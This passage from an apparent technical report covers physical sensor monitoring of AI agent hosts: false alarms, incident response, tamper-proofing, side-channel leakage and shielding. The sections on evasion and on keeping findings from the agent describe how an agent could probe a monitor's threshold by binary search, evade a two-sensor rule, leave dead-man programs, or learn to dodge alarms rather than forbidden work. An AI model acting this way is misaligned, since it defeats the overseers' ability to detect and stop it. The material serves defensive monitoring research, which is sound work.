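detection: 1.00 × 0.95 = 95%

Even a mediocre second sensor cuts false alarms from 50 a day to 2.5 and raises the share of alarms that are correct from 0.85% to 14%.

Now suppose that a legitimate but undeclared software update runs for about seven minutes a day and always sets off both sensors. It takes up 0.5% of the records. If each sensor's overall false-positive rate stays the same, the combined rate becomes

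0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0066 × 0.0452 ≈ 0.53%

where 0.0066 and 0.0452 are the sensors' false-positive rates for the rest of the day. The host now produces 23 false alarms a day, 22 of them from the update, and only 1.8% of alarms are right. An unusual job changes the processor's current and its radio emissions together, so two physical sensors on one machine will often share their mistakes. A hot room or a failing power supply could have the same effect.

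Two sensors may also agree because the verifier compares both with the same false record of declared work. Similarly, Lu (2026) argues in *Safe AI Evaluation* that several AI or human supervisors judging an agent's actions may rely on the same incorrect information, so their agreement does not establish safety.

Requiring both sensors to agree also makes evasion easier, because an attacker has to evade only one of them. If the second sensor were a network tap, an archive that stayed on the local disk would never produce an alarm. Raising an alarm when either sensor fires would prevent this, but in the example with the current probe it would produce about 264 false alarms a day. A sensible compromise is to keep every flag and use the second sensor to decide which ones to investigate first.

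Sorting false alarms by cause may help more than either rule. Erbacher argues that researchers should study false positives as closely as detected attacks, and says nobody has validated the common claim that analysts can quickly skip the trivial ones. In the software-update example, declaring the update and recording it properly would remove 22 of the 23 daily alarms.

### What an alarm establishes

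An alarm from a monitor built on declared work shows that the host departed from that work, but not that anyone acted maliciously. A higher score doesn't show malice either, because hidden training, ordinary training and unrelated programs all scored in the same narrow range on Kimpson's monitor. The monitor also flagged every window of a run that calculated training updates but discarded them all, so no model was trained. An alarm from a classifier trained on attacks supports the slightly more specific conclusion that the activity resembles a recorded attack, but a legitimate archiving job might resemble one too.

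Kimpson compares an alarm with an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but may have a legitimate explanation, such as an honest error or a necessary change of plan. The 2022 safeguards glossary of the IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear sites, distinguishes a "discrepancy" from a more serious "anomaly". A discrepancy is an inconsistency, for example between an operator's records and what inspectors observe, and it may turn out to have an innocent cause. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from the diversion of nuclear material, or a problem that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion.

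A single alarm from a monitor that raises 50 false alarms a day seems closer to a discrepancy than an anomaly, but it would become more like an anomaly if the operator could not explain it. The IAEA's examples of possible anomalies also include refusing inspectors access and tampering with their equipment. An inspector of agent hosts could reasonably treat both as possible anomalies too, regardless of what the sensor recorded.

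A missing signal also warrants investigation. Gan and colleagues suggest that a monitor should report "signal-degraded" during radio jamming instead of declaring the host clean.

### Responding without relying on the host

On 16 October 2026, the US standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which highly capable agents break out of their intended limits during training or evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices, which include preserving evidence, shutting down affected agents, revoking credentials and rebuilding from verified copies. They rely on detailed monitoring of the model, its software, the host and the network. A verifier who has only physical readings and does not trust the host could adapt the practices as follows.

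1. **Preserve the sensor data.** Save the raw signal from before and after the alarm, with times from an independent clock, along with the threshold and reference in use. ClawGuard's two radios produce about 80 MB a second, so keeping the last ten minutes at all times takes only 48 GB. If the monitor stores nothing but extracted features, nobody can reanalyse the signal later.
2. **Compare the alarm with external records.** These include the gateway's list of tool calls, the network tap, the model provider's transcript and the logs of any system the host contacted. An executive of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that investigators should treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and not as evidence.
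3. **Isolate the host by a separate path.** Disable its port on the network switch, or block its traffic at the DPU, using credentials that the host has never held. A compromised kernel can ignore a shutdown command or merely appear to obey it. Cutting the network before the power also preserves the contents of memory for investigators.
4. **Rebuild from trusted media.** Reinstall the operating system, agent runtime and tools from verified copies, not from a backup that the host made itself. Then check that the monitor, network restrictions and shutdown controls work before restarting the agent. The US practices also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would catch it.
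5. **Correct the reference if the alarm was false.** Record the legitimate job again on a clean machine and add the new recording to the reference. Adding the flagged recording itself is risky, because an attacker could have hidden extra work in it or set off the alarm for exactly this purpose. Repeat the positive controls afterwards.

Most alarms should go straight from the comparison to the correction, because nobody can rebuild a host 50 times a day. In the running example, the gateway's record would show no tool call at the time of the extra burst, and the tap would show 50 MB going to an unfamiliar address. That would justify isolating the host at once. If instead the company's update server had delivered a patch at that moment and the tap showed nothing else unusual, the alarm would probably be false.

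An outside inspector usually has no right to isolate or rebuild the operator's machine. The inspector can save the readings, compare them with the operator's declaration and ask for an explanation, but this gives an operator with something to hide time to prepare one.

Isolating one machine may not stop the agent's work, because agents can act through many tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports this concern from a May 2026 NIST workshop. Responders therefore also have to revoke the agent's passwords and access tokens. Lu adds that an agent may have scheduled tasks, delegated work to another agent, or left a program that acts when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Responders should disable such a program before they stop the agent, and have an independent check that everything has stopped. A current probe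 can help with part of that check, because a machine that is supposed to be off should draw almost no power.

### Automatic shutdown and human review

Human review takes minutes at best, while the stolen archive could leave the host in under a second. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. An automatic response is faster, but each false alarm then interrupts legitimate work. If each of ClawGuard's 50 daily false alarms stopped the host for ten minutes, the host would be down for more than eight hours a day. An attacker could also set off alarms deliberately to keep it down.

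The choice depends on how often alarms are right and what each mistake costs. Let *P* be the share of alarms that are right, *L* the loss that an immediate shutdown would prevent and *C* the cost of a needless one. Automatic shutdown is worthwhile if

*PL* > (1 − *P*)*C*

The loss prevented, *L*, has to be at least 116 times the cost of a needless shutdown when 0.85% of alarms are right, but only six times when 14% are right. *L* also shrinks the longer the shutdown is delayed. With ClawGuard's 20-second records, a shutdown would often come too late to save the archive, though it could still prevent a longer theft.

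The two responses can also be combined. A lone flag could automatically block connections to unlisted addresses, which is easy to reverse, while a person examines the evidence. The system could shut down the host only if an external record supported the alarm. Loss of the monitor may also justify an automatic stop. The US practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

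The right balance also depends on what the host is doing. Lu suggests that some high-risk evaluations justify a lower threshold and closer review, while everyday monitoring has to limit workload and interruptions. At 180 records an hour, a 5% false-positive rate during a sensitive job would produce only nine false alarms an hour. In a safely contained test, evaluators may also let an agent continue after an alarm to see what it does next, but Lu says they must stop it if it could affect real systems or people, exceeds agreed limits or becomes too hard to monitor.

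### Keeping findings from the agent

Lu recommends "silent monitoring", in which the monitor sends its observations only to the people overseeing the agent. The monitor does not question the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or write findings anywhere the agent can read them. An agent that learns of an alarm may realise it is being watched and change its behaviour.

An agent could also use the alarms to find the threshold. Suppose it wants to know how long a forbidden command can run unnoticed, and the answer is below 60 seconds. If the monitor always responds the same way and the agent learns whether each attempt raised an alarm, the agent can test the midpoint of the remaining range each time. After ten attempts, it would know the answer to within 0.06 seconds. The same method would work on a noisy monitor but take more attempts.

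If developers penalise a model during training whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the model may learn to avoid alarms instead of avoiding the forbidden work. The US practices recommend "training-safe recovery", which means responding to an incident without reinforcing the behaviour that caused it or making later incidents harder to detect.

Alerts can accidentally reveal findings to the agent if they go to a mailbox, chat channel or ticket system it can open, so they should be sent elsewhere. The agent in the running example can send email, and many agents can also read it. Lu acknowledges that findings kept from the agent cannot directly correct its behaviour. An agent that makes an unintentional mistake may repeat it until somebody changes its instructions or permissions.

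Isolating a host may reveal that something set off an alarm, especially if the host returns with new restrictions. The verifier could make isolation less informative by occasionally isolating and rebuilding hosts that have raised no alarm. This would also test whether the response works. A CISA specialist quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* warned operators of critical infrastructure that small, separate tests can give false confidence, and that only a test of the whole system shows whether isolation works.

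## Protecting the sensor and the data it collects

Gan and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with ClawGuard's radios, and Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe. Outside a laboratory, the verifier has to ensure that both assumptions hold. It also has to protect the data the sensor collects, because a signal that reveals that a folder was stolen can also reveal secrets the operator is entitled to keep.

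### Custody from purchase to installation

A security team that monitors its own company's hosts can buy a sensor from an ordinary supplier, test it and lock it in the server room. Outside inspection is harder because the operator may fear that the sensor contains hidden equipment for spying or sabotage, and the inspector may fear that the operator will tamper with the sensor.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator and the inspector agree on one simple, published design. The operator would scan each device for additions, dismantle a random sample, and limit what the devices can transmit. The inspector would rely on a trusted supply chain and tamper-evident enclosures, and regularly examine a random sample of the enclosures. If an operator had altered a tenth of a large set of sensors, inspectors who examined 29 at random would find at least one altered sensor about 95% of the time,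 provided they could recognise the alteration.

Sampling does not help when there is only one sensor. For a single agent host, a workable chain of custody might be:

1. Buy several identical units. Choose one at random for the host, keep one as a reference and take one apart.
2. Generate a signing key inside the chosen unit, and record the matching public key, which lets others check its signatures.
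3. Install the unit with both parties present. Seal the clamp or antenna in position as well as the box.
4. Record the signal while the host is idle and while it runs a known load.
5. Check the seals at unannounced times, and repeat the installation tests after any repair.

A seal reveals a break-in but does not prevent one. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposal for blocking covert signals, suggests embedding electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles. The auditors record the particles' exact positions, which an intruder would struggle to reproduce. This method detects only tampering that occurs after manufacture.

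*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes an enclosure that wipes the device's signing key when it detects tampering. The detection circuit is separate from the processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. A sensor built this way would stop producing valid signatures after a break-in, and the verifier would notice almost at once.

### From the probe to a signed reading

The sensor needs its own power supply and its own cable to the verifier's recorder. If it shares the host's network connection, signing the data stops the host from altering it but not from discarding it.

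The sensor can divide its data into short blocks and sign each one. For block *i*, the signature would be

*S*ᵢ = Sign(*K*, device identity, *i*, *t*ᵢ, *N*, hash of the data)

where *K* is the key inside the sensor, *t*ᵢ is the time on the sensor's clock and *N* is the latest random number from the verifier. A gap in the block numbers reveals a missing block. The random number also provides a check on the clock. If the verifier sends *N* at 10:00:00 and receives a block containing it at 10:00:02, the sensor must have signed the block within those two seconds.

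An operator may object to these incoming numbers because a hidden function in the sensor could treat one of them as a command. The two sides could avoid this risk by generating each number jointly, using a coin-flip protocol like the one in Cankaya and colleagues' network gateway.

Protecting the data takes little power. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) describes a small processor that encrypts data on its way from a sensor. The protection raised the system's estimated power use from 118 to 368 milliwatts and required 2.6 times as much programmable logic, but did not reduce clock speed. The extra 250 milliwatts matters on a battery-powered device but is negligible compared with the power a server uses.

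A signature protects readings only after the sensor converts its signal to numbers. If somebody moves the clamp to another cable, the sensor will sign accurate readings of the wrong machine. The seal therefore has to cover the clamp, the wire to the converter and the part of the host's cable inside the clamp.

### Reporting a lost signal as a fault

A monitor with only two outputs, "alarm" and "clean", will report a failed sensor as one or the other. It needs a third output, "fault", for periods when it cannot assess the host.

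Some of the processing that makes detectors reliable also hides sensor faults. Kimpson's 25 features ignore the overall strength of the signal, and ClawGuard rescales its features within each recording session. If a clamp works loose and the signal halves, the features may barely change until the signal is too weak to distinguish from noise. A disconnected probe might even resemble an idle GPU, which counts as declared work. The verifier should therefore store the absolute signal strength separately and compare it with the level measured at installation.

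A small test source can check the probe more directly. For a current clamp, this could be an extra loop of wire through the clamp that carries a weak, known current at unpredictable times. Each pulse must appear in the sensor's readings at the right strength. This checks the equipment but not the classifier, so the verifier still needs positive controls on the host.

| Problem | Safeguard |
|---|---|
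| Someone moves, loosens or covers the sensor | A seal over its mounting, a camera, and a comparison with the original signal strength |
| Someone replaces the sensor | A signing key that never leaves the original device, and a seal with a unique pattern |
| Someone substitutes old data | Signed block numbers and fresh random numbers |
| Outside noise drowns the signal | A separate measurement of background noise, with a limit above which the monitor reports a fault |
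| The power or connection fails | Backup power, temporary storage in the sensor, and a fault for every missing block |

Gan and colleagues suggest a "signal-degraded" report, which is a fault state of this kind, but they have not tested it. The verifier should also report how much of the day the sensor was working, since "no alarms" means much less if the sensor was faulty for six hours. An attacker may cause faults deliberately, so a fault could trigger a block on connections to unlisted addresses until the sensor recovers.

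### What a recording can reveal

Spies have long used radio emissions. Researchers have recovered screen contents, passwords and encryption keys from such emissions, and any of these might be present on an agent host. If the language model runs on the host, the emissions can also reveal how the model works.

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the NDSS security conference, describes ModelSpy, an attack that uses a GPU's radio emissions to reconstruct a neural network's architecture, meaning its sequence of layers and their settings. Each type of layer reads and writes the GPU's memory in a different pattern, which changes the strength of the emissions. ModelSpy records signals around 5 GHz, removes noise and uses a neural network to identify which type of layer is running at each moment.

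Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy on five consumer GPUs and 260 architectures absent from the training data. It labelled 97.6% of moments correctly and identified 94.0% of layer settings, such as filter size, but the layer sequences it recovered would still need about 14 corrections per 100 layers on average. ModelSpy also does not recover the model's weights.

The attack needed no access to the host's software and no prior knowledge of the model. The antenna was normally a metre away, and a recording took about 0.12 seconds on average. In separate tests on one GPU, accuracy was above 86% at five metres but fell to 42.3% at seven. A concrete wall reduced accuracy by one percentage point. The attacker had to train the system on similar hardware beforehand, because accuracy averaged only 70.5% when the training and target GPUs came from different generations. Xiao and colleagues left the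 study of models spread across several GPUs to future work.

Text may also be at risk. Many language models use a "mixture of experts", in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked whether the list of chosen experts is enough to reconstruct the text. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model in which each of 24 layers chooses 4 experts out of 32. A single layer can make 35,960 different choices, which is about 15 bits of information. Over 24 layers, the maximum is

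24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits per token

The real total is lower because some choices are more common than others and the layers' choices overlap. It is still far more than needed, since identifying one token among the model's 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. After training on 100 million tokens, the decoder recovered 91.2% of tokens in 32-token passages.

This attack required much more access than ModelSpy. Nuriyev and Kulp gave the decoder the exact expert selections from every layer, rather than extracting them from a physical signal, and trained it on examples of text paired with selections. Earlier work had inferred selections from a GPU's performance counters, and Nuriyev and Kulp consider power or radio measurements another plausible source. A single current probe measures the combined current of everything the GPU is doing, so recovering 24 separate choices per token from it would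 be much harder. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a recording without text is harmless.

### Shielding and the outside receiver

Facilities that handle secrets often use metal enclosures and electrical filters to keep such signals in. This field of security is widely known by its NSA codename, TEMPEST. A shield that blocks the signals ModelSpy uses will also block those a radio monitor outside it needs. According to MIRI, some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. In open space, moving a receiver from one metre to 100 km away would weaken the signal by the same amount.

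MIRI's proposal, published in May 2026, would add shielding to existing data centres for a different reason. Network taps can verify what a cluster of GPUs is doing only if the operator has no hidden way to send data past them. In one experiment that MIRI cites, ordinary memory chips transmitted 100,000 bits per second through a 15 cm concrete wall. The proposal limits such channels using the Shannon–Hartley formula for the maximum rate of communication,

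*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* is the strength of the signal and *N* is the strength of the noise. Shielding reduces *S*, and a jammer inside the shield increases *N*. To limit a 1 GHz band to 1,000 bits per second, the signal has to be more than a million times weaker than the noise.

The example design encloses eight racks in sheet metal, with jammers and listening antennas inside. It also filters the power cables, grounds the cooling pipes and makes the cooling water fall a short distance through air, since a continuous stream can carry sound and electrical signals. MIRI estimates that the parts cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the value of the racks. That excludes guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart could disable or destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. The proposal came out of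 a three-week research sprint, and its cost estimate is a work in progress. MIRI recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone relies on the design.

The design allows leaks of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, but copying the 50 MB archive in the running example would take about 22 hours. The limit is therefore reasonable for protecting large models but much too loose for an agent host's files.

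Putting the monitor inside the shield would restore its access to the signal, but the jammer could still drown that signal out. MIRI wants the jammer to be orders of magnitude stronger than the racks' normal emissions, which ClawGuard measures. The antennas in the design are meant to detect covert transmissions, not recognise workloads. A receiver given the jamming signal can subtract it, and MIRI cites a demonstration that reduced such noise by 39 decibels, or a factor of about 8,000. It is unknown whether enough of a processor's weak signal would remain. The jammer could also pause while ClawGuard takes measurements, but ClawGuard needs half-second windows, and pauses that long would allow covert transmissions.

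A current probe is a better candidate. It sits on the cable, inside any filter at the edge of the enclosure, and uses frequencies far below those of most radio jamming. A slow power meter might even work from outside the enclosure, because the filters have to let mains power through and the power draw of a large training run repeats its pattern only about once a second.

Any sensor inside still has to send data out. Raw recordings would need a fast connection, whereas a one-byte status every second takes only 8 bits per second. If the sensor sends only that status, an operator or agent could pass very little information through the monitor by shaping its work. The operator would still have to trust that the sensor sends nothing else, so the two sides would again have to inspect its design and output cable.

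### Collecting less

Lowering the sampling rate seems the simplest way to protect secrets, but it works only if detection is still possible at a rate too low for an attacker to recover them.

| Use | Readings per second in the main tests | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting large training runs from simulated facility power | 20 | 2 is enough |
| Recognising training from a GPU's supply current (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 10 million | About 38,000 makes little difference |
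| Checking declared GPU work (Kimpson) | About 200,000 | Untested, but 99.3% of the training signal's variation is below 20 kHz |
| Recognising agent skills by radio (ClawGuard) | 20 million per radio | Untested |
| Reconstructing a model's architecture (ModelSpy) | 8 million | 10,000 after noise removal |

A facility meter that takes two readings per second averages over several passes through the kind of network ModelSpy reconstructs, so it cannot show individual layers. It may still reveal when a company is training and how long each training step takes.

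The GPU probe gives more cause for concern, since even 38,000 readings per second is well above the 10,000 that ModelSpy keeps. The comparison is imperfect because the probe measures current, while ModelSpy measures radio emissions. But Xiao and colleagues describe an earlier attack that recovered architectures with a sensor beside the GPU's power cable, where the monitoring probe also sits.

A much slower GPU monitor may be enough. A network that runs 100 layers in 0.12 seconds spends about 1.2 milliseconds on each. The extra rule that helped Gargiulo and Kulp catch disguised training looks for a drop in 20-millisecond averages, each of which would blur many layers together. Nobody has tested a detector that keeps only such averages. If one worked, a physical filter in front of the converter should limit its speed, because the verifier could quietly change a software setting.

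Processing the data inside the sensor exposes even less, because the raw signal never leaves it. ClawGuard's classifier is fast enough that computing power should not be a serious obstacle. This approach is less flexible, however, because both sides must approve every software update and there may be no recording to re-examine if an alarm is disputed.

Storing features instead of the raw signal is a compromise. At two bytes per reading, a probe like Kimpson's produces about 35 GB a day, while storing 25 four-byte features every second takes about 9 MB a day. That is probably too little data to reveal a model's layers, but it would still show when the GPU was busy and with what kind of work. Researchers have measured how well features detect attacks, but the studies covered here do not measure how much those features reveal about a model or its users.

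Keeping only the last ten minutes of raw data, except after an alarm, also limits what a thief can take at any one time. Slower tests, such as the day-long one for facility power, can run on stored scores instead of raw data. The sensor could encrypt the data so that decrypting it requires keys from both parties.

A verifier could also leave the raw recordings with the operator and keep only signed hashes of them, an arrangement that Cankaya and colleagues designed for network traffic. After an alarm, an operator with something to hide could claim to have lost the data, so the agreement would have to treat a missing recording as a possible violation.

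Reference recordings need separate protection. The verifier has to keep them, or at least their features, for as long as the monitor runs. They may be the most valuable data in the system to someone trying to train an attack, because each one is labeled with exactly what the host was doing.

### What the equipment costs

ClawGuard uses $1,500 of parts to monitor one laptop and produces 50 GB of features a day, or 18 TB a year. Cankaya and colleagues assume that hard drives cost about €18 per terabyte. At that price, storing a year of features would cost roughly €330, and storing a year of raw recordings would cost about €45,000, at least thirty times the price of the radios. Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for their demonstration gateway to cost little compared with the engineers' time.

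These figures are not enough to estimate the cost of monitoring a data centre. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring could require one sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but less accurate, and Kimpson has not tested one probe monitoring several GPUs. Putting a probe like Kimpson's on each of the 576 GPUs in MIRI's eight-rack example would produce about 20 TB of raw data a day, or 5 GB of features.

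Labour may be the larger expense. Gargiulo and Kulp expect an outside probe to need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the authority. Someone also has to stop each machine to fit its sensor, record its declared work over several days, replace broken seals and repeat the tests after repairs. None of the estimates here includes the cost of that work for even one rack, or of separating the radio signals of machines stacked a few centimetres apart.
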